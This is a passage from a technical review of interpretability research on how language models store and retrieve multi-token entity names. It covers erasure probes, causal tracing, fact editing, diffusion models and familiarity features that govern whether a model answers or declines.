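The list for Llama 2 includes "North Dakota" and "Mediterranean", but also "enn State". The list for Llama 3 includes "Royal Navy" and "its population was". Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's larger token vocabulary leaves longer expressions for the model to assemble. They point out that nobody has a true list of a model's units to compare with, so an odd entry could be a real unit or a mistake.

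Token erasure is clear when averaged over thousands of names, but it detects individual names poorly. Recall is low partly because the method requires a sequence to occur twice, which excludes any name mentioned only once. The method is also sensitive to the choice of final layer. When the researchers ended the comparison at layer 5 or layer 13 instead of layer 9, recall for Llama 2 fell from 1.6% to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

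In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes, which has a model write out what a vector represents, and found that parts of words become readable before the whole in Qwen3 30B. With "Layla" split into "L", "ay" and "la", the vector at "ay" produced "Lay" in the first layer, and the vector at "la" produced the full name in the fifth. They then used such vectors to create new vocabulary entries for languages that tokenizers split heavily, such as Odia, which needs about ten times as many tokens as English. For several languages in non-Latin scripts, these entries worked about 20 points better than entries made by simpler methods.

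### Having the model write the name

Morand and colleagues take the vector at the last token of a name, from layer $\ell$, and insert it where the model would normally receive a token embedding. Next to it they place a task vector $\theta_\ell$, trained to make the model write out the name. They train one task vector for each layer and leave the model unchanged. Phi-2, a Microsoft model, has vectors of 2,560 dimensions, so only 2,560 numbers are trained per layer, far too few to memorise the 7,820 different names in the training set. By comparison, a single erasure probe for Llama 2 has about 131 million weights.

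The names came from CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset of texts in which people have marked the names. Vectors from the middle layers worked best, and Pythia 6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3 each reproduced up to 65% of the test names exactly. About 13% of the names are single tokens, which are easy. Even if a model that reached 65% got all of those right, it also recovered about 60% of the longer names.

As a control, the researchers trained new task vectors for random three-token sequences from the same texts, each ending at the end of a word. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these. The comparison may exaggerate the difference between names and other sequences, because the random sequences weren't chosen to be as common as the names. A name's frequency in the Pile predicted recovery better than its token count did, though longer names also tend to be rarer.

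When the researchers gave Phi-2 only the token embedding of the last token, before any layer had run, it still wrote 33% of the names correctly, which is a stricter baseline than 9%. Some of these were single-token names, and some last tokens are distinctive enough for the model to guess the rest. The layers therefore account for about 31 percentage points of Phi-2's 64% accuracy.

Many of the failures were close in meaning:

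| Original name | What Phi-2 wrote |
|---|---|
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone |
| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber |
| M. Waugh | J. Waugh |
| Alba Berlin | Berlin |
| Rangoon | Yangon |

"Yangon" is another name for the same city, but it counts as an error because the scoring requires an exact match. The 65% is therefore a lower limit on how often the vector identifies the right entity.

### Copying the name from the text

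Phi-2 wrote the right name 93% of the time when it could also see the original text. It then only had to find the name and copy it, so this result is weak evidence of how much of the name the last token holds. Morand and colleagues conclude that models don't generally store a whole name there, because they can fetch its tokens from the text when they need them.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe concept induction heads, which are attention heads that could do this fetching. They copy a whole word or name and tend to attend to its last token, whereas token induction heads copy one token at a time and attend to the next token to be copied. To find concept induction heads, the researchers wrote a string of random tokens followed by a name, then repeated the random tokens. They looked for heads that raised the probability of the name's second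 token before the model had written the first. The strongest of these heads affected names at least three times as much as any head affected random sequences.

The two kinds of head carry different information. With its 32 strongest token induction heads disabled, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it had been repeating word for word. So a last token that holds a name's meaning but not its spelling is enough to reproduce the name when the text is available, because token induction heads can supply the spelling. Nobody has checked whether Phi-2 uses these heads in the name-writing task.

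Random sequences remained difficult even when the model had access to the text. Phi-2 reproduced at most 19% of them, although it only had to find the last token and copy it and the two before it. One reason may be that a name has a beginning the model can detect, while a random sequence does not. *ToMMeR* (2025) uses this idea to detect names, scoring a candidate span by how well its vectors match one another and by the vectors around its last token. The method may also be partly responsible, since a single trained vector could be a poor way to make a model count back three tokens.

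### Why both results can hold

A linear probe has to detect " Michael" with one fixed list of weights, learned from ordinary text. Suppose the early layers replace the two tokens of "Michael Jordan" with a direction for the man. To detect " Michael" from that direction, the probe would need weights that include it and the directions for every other well-known Michael. The probe could learn this only from examples, and the typical test sequence never occurred in its training text.

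The name appeared many times in the language model's training data, and the model's later layers can turn the man's identity back into his name, as they must whenever the model mentions him. The vector can therefore be enough for the model to write the name even when the probe fails. On this reading, the probes show that a name's tokens are no longer stored the way tokens in ordinary text are. Another linear probe, trained on many mentions of the same names, might still recover them.

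The writing test relies on the decoder's own knowledge, which makes such methods unreliable for facts. This is less of a problem for the claim that the vector identifies the name, because the vector still has to distinguish one name from thousands of others. But the test can't show that the vector stores the tokens, and the errors suggest that it often doesn't. "Carlo Mazzone" shares no word with "Roberto Mancini", so in that case the vector had lost even the token at its own position, though it kept something about the person. The two Waughs show, however, that token information sometimes survives.

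The studies used different models, so they haven't shown both effects in the same vectors. The closest comparison is in Llama 2 7B, where Kaplan and colleagues recovered most multi-token words from layers 5 to 7. Those layers are within the range where the erasure probes become less able to identify the tokens of such words.

Information about spelling can also remain in parts of the vector that particular heads read. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) combined the weights of 80 concept induction heads into a single matrix and applied it to last-token vectors from Llama 2 7B. They tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, for which the closest vector should be Beijing. The transformation raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. A matrix built from token induction heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance =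 dancing. These vectors therefore contain information about both meaning and spelling, but many of the words were probably single tokens, for which no erasure is expected.

Rarer names are missing from the last token's vector even though a vector of that size can hold them. Morand and colleagues trained vectors from scratch to make the model write a chosen name, and this worked for almost any name of reasonable length. The model usually doesn't need to store the name there.

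### The Entity Lens

The same task vectors work on any token, not just the last token of a name. Morand and colleagues call this method the Entity Lens, and it extends the logit lens to names of any length. They tried it in Phi-2 on the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", which names neither Paris nor the Eiffel Tower. At "Lights", the lens gave "City of Lights" at layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 and "Paris" at layer 26. At "landmark", it gave "Eiffel Tower" at the final layer.

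The lens always produces a name, whether or not the vector represents one. It gave "U.S. News & World Report" for the embedding of "The". It also gives a single answer instead of a ranked list like the logit lens's, so a reader can't see how close the alternatives were.

A second version of the lens also gives the model the sentence, which makes its output harder to interpret. For "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", it produced "Mandelbrot" at "latter", which Morand and colleagues take as a sign that the model has resolved the reference. But it produced the same output from the plain token embedding of "latter", which contains no information about the rest of the sentence, so at that layer, at least, the name must have come from the text rather than the vector.

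### The last token or the average of all tokens?

If the last token holds only part of the name, the vectors at the other tokens might supply the rest. Morand and colleagues tested this in Phi-2 by averaging the vectors of all $n$ tokens of a name at the same layer:

$$\bar z^{\,\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^{\ell}$$

Averaging the name's tokens recovered the name better than using the last token alone, raising accuracy from 33% to 51% with plain token embeddings. Some of the remaining errors had the tokens in the wrong order, such as "YALIT" for "ITALY", as expected because averaging discards order. In the middle layers, the last token alone reached 64%, so the model does more there than add the name's tokens together.

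Recovery also improved when a trained linear map "cleaned" the vector before the model processed it, possibly by removing material unrelated to the name. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds that one token's vector can hold information about both the current entity and the previous one, along largely perpendicular directions.

Averaging or cleaning the vectors made it harder to get from an entity to a related one. The researchers trained a linear map on 50 landmarks to turn a landmark's vector into its country's vector, then had Phi-2 write the country's name. Phi-2 wrote the right country 74% of the time with unaltered last-token vectors, and less often with the altered ones. Other relations gave similar results.

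A calculation shows why averaging could have this effect. Suppose the fact is present only at the last token of a three-token name, with strength 1, and each token adds independent noise of the same size. Averaging reduces the fact's strength to 1/3 but the noise only to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, so the fact becomes about 42% weaker relative to the noise. Information about each token of the name weakens in the same way, but the average includes information about tokens that the last position lacked.

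Morand and colleagues' results on names support the conclusion that the last token doesn't reliably preserve a name's wording. They make a broader claim, that their results challenge the assumption that the last token captures the full meaning of an entity. In their test of related entities, the last token did better than the average. That test is closer to the multi-token embedding hypothesis, that facts about the entity are linearly readable at the last token. A vector could lose every token of "Eiffel Tower" and still be a good multi-token embedding if "France" could be read from it. But doing better than an average doesn't show that the last token holds all the facts, since some could also be readable at earlier tokens of the name.

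## Which token positions carry the facts about an entity?

Researchers can compare positions directly by damaging the information about an entity everywhere and then restoring it at one position at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) called this causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the same model.

In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers save the vector at every position and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token embeddings of the subject, the entity the prompt is about, and the model usually loses the answer. The restoration run has the same noise, but the researchers put back one saved vector and let the model continue from there. With $P$ for the probability of the correct answer,

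$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If the indirect effect of a vector is close to the total effect, restoring that vector is nearly enough to recover the answer.

### The last subject token in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

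This result bears on whether a model combines the tokens of a name at the last one or keeps them separate until it predicts the answer. If GPT-2 XL kept them separate, restoring only the last token would seldom help, because the noise would still hide the rest of the name. The exceptions would be names whose last token is distinctive enough to identify the subject.

The researchers also restored MLP and attention outputs separately, across several neighbouring layers at a time because a single layer contributes little. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

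Restoring a vector that only identified the Space Needle would also bring back "Seattle" if later layers looked up the city. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored a vector while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, which shows that they depend on later MLPs, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. This matches the order in Pythia, where MLP layers add the sport at the name's last token before attribute-extracting heads read it. But layer 15 is 31% of the way through GPT-2 XL, deeper than the 10–20% where multi-token embeddings reportedly form.

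### Does tracing show where to edit a fact?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing facts. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the layer's usual activity at the subject's last token makes the model state a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test, ROME made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary training of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so changing the answer is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location.

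Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer for each of 652 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, the two should be positively correlated. At layer 6, where researchers usually edit GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

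Part of the reason may be that edit success was close to its maximum, averaging above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. However, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They also designed a version of editing closer to tracing, in which the edit has to restore the correct answer from a noisy prompt. Tracing did predict success there, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

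An edit may succeed at a layer other than the one that stores the fact, because each layer adds to the residual stream. A large enough addition at one layer can outweigh a fact that another layer writes, without removing it. If this is right, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores a fact, but tracing can still show which vectors carry it. Hase and colleagues call tracing a reasonable way to localise information. For each layer they used the largest effect at any token, so their results concern the choice of layer and do not affect the finding about the last token.

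### Attention and MLPs in other model families

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeats causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model knew. All four families showed strong effects in early layers at the last subject token. In most GPT and Llama models, the effect came mainly through the MLPs. Early attention also had a large effect in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built from Qwen.

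Other tests in the same study make this difference less clear-cut. The researchers chose the attention or MLP layers where the tracing effect was most concentrated, held them at their corrupted values while restoring a clean vector, and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention held corrupted | MLPs held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
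| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

On this measure, the Qwen models depend on their MLPs as much as the others do. The researchers argue that the test underestimates the role of attention, because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. They therefore set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and measured the effect with a version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate. Zeroing early attention substantially lowered this rate in the two Qwen-based models in the table.

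That result doesn't show that attention stores the facts. Early attention also gathers the tokens of a name, so removing it would damage recall even if the MLPs stored all the facts. There were also exceptions, since early attention mattered in GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 3B, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built from Qwen gave inconsistent results. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also traced Qwen2.5 7B and found that early attention contributed, but less than the MLPs. The families therefore seem to differ in how much early attention adds at the last subject token, and the evidence that Qwen models store facts in attention is weak.

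### Subjects of a single token

Assembling names from several tokens can't fully explain why Qwen depends more on early attention. The cross-architecture study tested four models on 100 single-token subjects, which need no assembling, and early attention remained important in the two Qwen-based models.

In all four models, the effect at the token immediately after the subject was also larger in this test than it had been for longer names. The researchers suggest that a model accumulates facts over the tokens of a long name and consolidates them at the last one. A one-token name has no earlier tokens to accumulate facts over, so recall may continue at the next word, which usually belongs to the relation ("is", "plays").

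This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers had to reword the prompts and use different subjects, and either change could have shifted the effect. Restoring the vector at the position after the name also can't show whether the fact was retrieved there or moved there from the subject. Still, recall appears to concentrate at the last token of a name but not to be limited to it.

### Does causal attention explain the concentration?

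In the models discussed so far, the last token is the first position that can attend to the whole name. If this were the only reason that facts concentrate at the last token, the concentration should disappear in a model that attends in both directions, where every token of the name can attend to all the others.

Masked diffusion language models allow such a test. They learn to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of mask tokens and replaces them over several steps. Park and Jo traced two of these models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, and compared each with an ordinary model of the same depth and similar size. They added eight mask tokens to each prompt and read the answer at the first one.

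In both diffusion models, the strongest early effect was still at the last subject token and still came mainly from MLPs in the early and middle layers, but it was weaker and more spread out across layers and positions. Effects tend to be stronger for facts that a model is more confident about, so the researchers compared facts to which the models gave similar probabilities. The table shows the largest share of the lost probability that restoration at the last subject token recovered, for three of their nine groups.

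| Probability of the answer in the clean run | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71% | 16% | 76% | 34% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 59% | 23% | 74% | 45% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model scored lower than its partner in every group, so causal attention probably explains some but not all of the concentration.

Dream is weaker evidence than LLaDA on this point. Its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a model with causal attention, so Dream may have inherited the use of the last token from it. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so inheritance can't explain its result. Park and Jo traced three other diffusion models, but two of them also started from ordinary models and the third is a later version of LLaDA. The evidence that causal attention isn't the full explanation therefore comes mainly from the LLaDA family.

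One of those further models, DiffuGPT-m, had its strongest tracing effect at the first subject token, but edits to it succeeded more often at the last subject token (91%) than at the first (62%). In the other two models, edits succeeded 95% and 96% of the time at the last subject token, 68% and 65% at the first, and no more than 41% at the token after the name. So position affects how well an edit works, but the best position for editing isn't always the one with the strongest tracing effect.

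It is unclear why LLaDA would favour the last token. It may be partly because the last word of an English name is often the most informative, as with surnames, but Park and Jo didn't test this.

### What the subject's vector contains in a diffusion model

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, examined LLaDA and Dream in more detail, but they restored all the subject's tokens together, so their tracing can't show whether the last one matters more than the others. They accepted the location that Park and Jo found and asked what the model reads there.

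When the subject was hidden behind mask tokens instead of corrupted with noise, restoring its vectors throughout layers 0 to 8 of LLaDA brought back 94% of the lost probability. Restoring only the attention output of layer 0 brought back 24%, and restoring only the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 8 brought back 78%. The subject's positions carried most of the effect until about layers 25 to 28, when the effect moved to the masked position where the model gives its answer.

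Guo and colleagues then restricted the subject's tokens to attending to only one part of the prompt in layer 0. Attention only to the words for the relation, such as "is located in", preserved 84% of that layer's effect, while attention only among the subject's own tokens preserved 21%. They conclude that layer 0 mixes the relation into the subject's vector and that the early MLPs use this mixture to look up the fact.

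The 84% is hard to interpret, because in layer 0 a relation word supplies the same information whatever the subject is. The subject can change only the attention weights on that word. Some of the effect may come from making every answer of the right type more likely, such as every city.

A retrieval test gives clearer evidence that the relation is in the vector. The researchers used an entity's vector from a question to choose among four statements about that entity, each stating a different kind of fact. When they subtracted what the relation words had added in layer 0, accuracy in choosing the statement fell to chance, though the vector still identified the entity every time. When they replaced that contribution with one from another relation, the vector tended to match that relation's statement.

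In these diffusion models, the subject's vector therefore depends on the question from the first layer on, whereas a multi-token embedding has to work for any question that might follow the name.

### Tokens that carry two entities at once

Facts about an entity can also reach positions well after its name. *Slot Machines* studies this with facts stated in the text, such as a story's description of an invented character, Alice, as brave. The experiments above instead used facts the model learned during training, such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle, and the prompt only named the entity.

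The researchers wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Each character's description was four sentences long and implied one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "curious". They saved the vector at each full stop from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3 32B and used it to try to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

An ordinary linear probe looks for each trait along one direction, but a model might use one direction for "this character is patient" and another for "the previous character was patient". The researchers therefore trained several linear classifiers, called slots, together with a router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets. For character $e$ at position $t$, the predicted probabilities are

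$$p_{e,t} = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^{\top} h_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_{e,t} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(R_e^{\top} h_t\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector, $W_k$ holds the weights of slot $k$, $R_e$ is the router for character $e$, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The slots' roles emerged in training, without the researchers assigning them.

| Slots | Accuracy on held-out prompts |
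|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% |
| 3 | 54.2% |
| 4 | 56.3% |

Guessing would give 6.7%. These averages combine very different cases. The four-slot probe was nearly perfect on the character the text was describing and did well on the one before. It did much worse on earlier characters, except the first in the list.

Predicting the previous character as well as the current one would account for most of the jump from one slot to two. The current character makes up 22% of the predictions and the previous character another 19%. A probe that was always right about the current character and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that was also always right about the previous character would score about 46%. The probe's two main slots did specialise, one in the current character and the other in the previous one, and their weights were nearly uncorrelated (0.11).

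The researchers used short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." to test whether the model uses the information in both slots. When they asked the model who came after Alice, patching the vectors at Bob's tokens changed the answer. The model therefore uses the information about Alice that it has copied to Bob's tokens. It also uses such copies to judge whether neighbouring characters have opposite traits. When the researchers pushed a cool character's vectors towards "the previous character was uncool", the model became more likely to report that the two characters' traits conflicted.

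A probe can read Alice's height at Bob's tokens, but the model doesn't use that copy to answer direct questions about her. When the model was asked whether anyone was tall, or which character was tall, patching Alice's tokens changed the answer, but patching Bob's had virtually no effect.

The characters were invented, so these experiments don't show whether a model also copies a stored fact, such as Michael Jordan's sport, to the next person mentioned.

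Models also have trouble when a sentence makes one token carry two relationships. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" belongs to both people. The researchers added a second sentence with the roles reversed and "drinks" as the object, then asked who did what. A model that kept one relationship per object and guessed the other would be right 75% of the time. Qwen3 32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger models made regular mistakes, although most were nearly perfect when each relationship had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently correct. They may keep both relationships at "food" or move one to a neighbouring token, but the researchers couldn't examine their vectors to find out.

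## How do context, obscurity and shared names change the representation?

By definition, a multi-token embedding represents a name regardless of what the rest of the text is about. The athlete prompts didn't fully test this independence from context, because each began with a line saying that Tiger Woods plays golf. That line could have made Pythia 2.8B add a sport to the name's vector when the name alone would not have.

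### A name with nothing before it

To rule this out, Google DeepMind gave Pythia only a start marker and a name, such as "George Brett", and applied the sport probe built from L16H20 to the last token. Accuracy fell only a little, though the researchers plotted the drop without giving a number. After layer 6, removing the context and averaging out attention from layer 2 onwards together lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, so removing the context alone probably lowered it by less.

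The start marker was there because models often give the first token of a text an extremely long vector and process it differently from other tokens. Without the marker, "George" would have been the first token. Pythia's developers didn't train it with a dedicated start marker, but the same token separated documents in its training data, so it often came just before a new text.

The test shows that Pythia looks up an athlete's sport without any hint that sport is relevant, but not that the vector is the same in every context. Google DeepMind also reports that writing "Mr Michael Jordan" instead of "Michael Jordan" didn't substantially change the vector, but "Mr" adds almost no information about which man the text means.

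Other facts may take more layers to become readable. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) also presents names alone to Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, here the names of places and historical figures. In Pythia, 97% of these names span more than one token, and the median is three tokens. The study probes ten depths and uses a validation set to choose one. It chose layer 24 of 32 for places in both models. For historical figures, it chose layer 28 in Pythia and layer 24 in Llama 2. These choices are another sign that telling three sports apart is an easy case, though they don't show how much worse the early layers did.

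### How far back the early layers reach

The early layers need only the last few tokens of the text to combine the tokens of a name. Google DeepMind therefore tested a stronger hypothesis, that the first 10–20% of layers specialise in nearby text at every token, and that information from more than about ten tokens back arrives later. If this is false, the multi-token embedding hypothesis could still be true, because it concerns only the last tokens of known names and allows the early layers to do other work, such as detecting the language of the text.

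The researchers took arbitrary passages from the Pile and saved the residual-stream vector at a token. They then cut the passage down to the last few tokens, ran the model again and saved the new vector at the same token. At each layer, they centred both vectors by subtracting the average vector over all tokens, then took their cosine similarity. Centring matters because residual-stream vectors often have a large part in common. If two vectors share a part of length 3 and each has an unrelated part of length 1, their cosine similarity is 9/10 before centring and 0 after.

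When the researchers kept five tokens, the similarity was highest in the early layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, then roughly levelled off, and rose again in the final layer. Keeping five tokens gave a much higher similarity than keeping one, even just after the first layer, so the early layers do draw heavily on nearby tokens. The pattern across layers would not be enough to show this. If the current token dominated the vector and each layer changed it slightly, the two runs would also start out similar and drift apart, however the work was divided among the layers, but keeping five tokens would then be little better than keeping one.

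They call the specialisation "soft" because the similarity stayed below 1 even in the early layers, and was usually not close to 1 even with ten tokens. Some information from further back therefore reaches the vector from the start. They suggest squaring the scores to interpret them. If a vector holds 100 independent pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 means that the two runs share about 81 of them. This assumes that the truncated run lacks the other 19. If it had unrelated information in their place, the same similarity would mean that the runs share 90.

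The gradual fall up to layer 10 also suggests that much of the information from distant context enters in those layers. Pythia looks up an athlete's sport in layers 2 to 6, so it probably takes in some of that information during the lookup.

Similarity differed greatly between kinds of token, which the averages don't show. The researchers sorted tokens into punctuation, 23 common words such as "the" and "which", other tokens made of letters (including word fragments), and a remainder. Just after the first layer, with ten tokens kept, the similarity was extremely high for the other tokens made of letters, notably lower for common words and the remainder, and lower still for punctuation. The last token of a name would usually belong to the group with the highest similarity.

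Google DeepMind's explanations for these differences are guesses. The model may start relating "the" to distant text sooner than it does a word fragment, because "the" can be understood on its own while a fragment means little until the model has joined it to its neighbours. A comma may collect information about a clause longer than ten tokens. Cutting the text could also make an ordinary full stop a default target for attention heads, as the line break was in the athlete prompts. That would lower the similarity without any long-range processing.

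### Names the model doesn't recognise

If a model has learned no facts about a person, its early layers have none to add to the name's representation. Pythia's MLP layers output shorter vectors for unfamiliar names than for the names of real athletes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for more specific signals of familiarity in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

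They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then ran sparse autoencoders on the vector at the last token of each name. For every feature $j$, they calculated how much more often it was active on one group than on the other:

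$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}, \qquad s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of entities on which the feature is active. A feature active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones has a known score of 0.85. To find general features, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity.

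The best "known" feature in the smaller Gemma model was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown features were active more often on these and the known features less often.

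The scores rose through the early layers and levelled off at around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller model, later than multi-token embeddings reportedly form. This order makes sense if the model's familiarity signal depends partly on whether the early layers have retrieved any facts, but Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this.

### What the familiarity features do

The researchers next changed the strength of these features in the chat versions of the models, which their developers had trained to decline some questions they can't answer. They added a feature's direction $d$ to the residual stream:

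$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

In the smaller Gemma model, adding the unknown feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer when the researchers added the known feature. Refusals fell sharply when they changed the weights so that no component could write along the unknown direction. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

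Two details limit what the added directions show about names. With $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, each addition was about twice as long as the vector it was added to, far more than an ordinary name would produce. The researchers also added the direction at the tokens that mark the end of the user's question, so some of the effect may have bypassed the name's vector. Changing the weights avoids the first problem because it removes a signal instead of exaggerating one, but it affects every position, not only the name's.

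Ferrando and colleagues found much the same circuit in Gemma 2 as in Pythia, with attribute-extracting heads that attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown feature only at the last token of the name reduced these heads' attention to that token, even for known entities, and adding the known feature increased it. The vector at that token therefore seems to carry both facts about the entity and a signal that affects whether later heads read them.

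### Predicting how much a model knows

Familiarity isn't all or nothing, since a model may know a politician's party but not his birthplace. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe to predict what share of questions about an entity a model would answer correctly. They gave the model the text "This document describes" followed by the name, took the vectors at the last token from three consecutive layers about three-quarters of the way through, and averaged them into a single vector $z$. The prediction is

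$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot z}}$$

where $\theta$ is a list of trained weights. The data covered 3,472 entities, with 5.3 questions each on average, and the researchers tested the probe on entities it hadn't seen. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy.

| Predictor | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 6B | Pythia 12B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
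| Views of the entity's Wikipedia page | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Output of the last MLP layer | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Output of the last attention layer | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| The entity's vector | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

A correlation of 0.64 means the probe accounts for about 41% of the differences between entities. Probes also predicted the share of correct claims in biographies the models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 in the two models tested.

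Page views are a poor predictor partly because they are so unevenly distributed. When Gottesman and Geva used a version of the logarithm of page views instead, its correlation for Vicuna's biographies was 0.65, close to the probe's 0.66. The probe led by more in every other case, so the vector holds more than a measure of popularity.

A name's vector may partly encode the type of entity. A version of the probe that reads the vector as vocabulary words gave positive weight to words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie", and negative weight to numbers, abbreviations and word endings. Gottesman and Geva suggest that vectors containing little knowledge promote less meaningful tokens. But if a model answers questions about films better than average, a probe could also score well by detecting only that a name belongs to a film.

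Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the score tracks knowledge of a particular entity. They trained Llama 2 7B further on text about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. On average, the share of correct answers about that entity rose by 0.16, and the score of a probe trained beforehand rose by 0.18.

Accuracy on other entities fell, but their scores stayed about the same. For 85 entities whose average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, the researchers copied the vectors at the name's tokens from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer of the same fine-tuned model, bypassing the layers in between. This restored average accuracy to within 0.01 of its original level. The facts were apparently still in the vectors, and later layers had stopped the model from stating them. Because the researchers copied the vectors for all of the name's tokens, the result doesn't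 show that the last token alone held the facts.

The probe also doesn't show which facts a model knows. It might predict that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but not show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. Because the probe reads layers well past the middle of the model, it gives little evidence of how much of this knowledge is present after the early layers.

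### When a familiar name leads to a wrong answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 article in Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The article uses attribution graphs, which are simplified maps of how a model's features influence one another and the answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. When given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue as ordinary text, it wrote "Pickleball".

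In the graph for the question, a group of "can't answer" features produces the refusal. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this effect, and any name seems to activate them at first. Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features that suppress the refusal.

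When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced uncertain answers such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline to answer the question about Jordan. Most of the changes had to be large compared with the features' natural strength, which the researchers take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

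The same mechanism can explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. These features may reflect an estimate, based on the name, of whether the model will have an answer.

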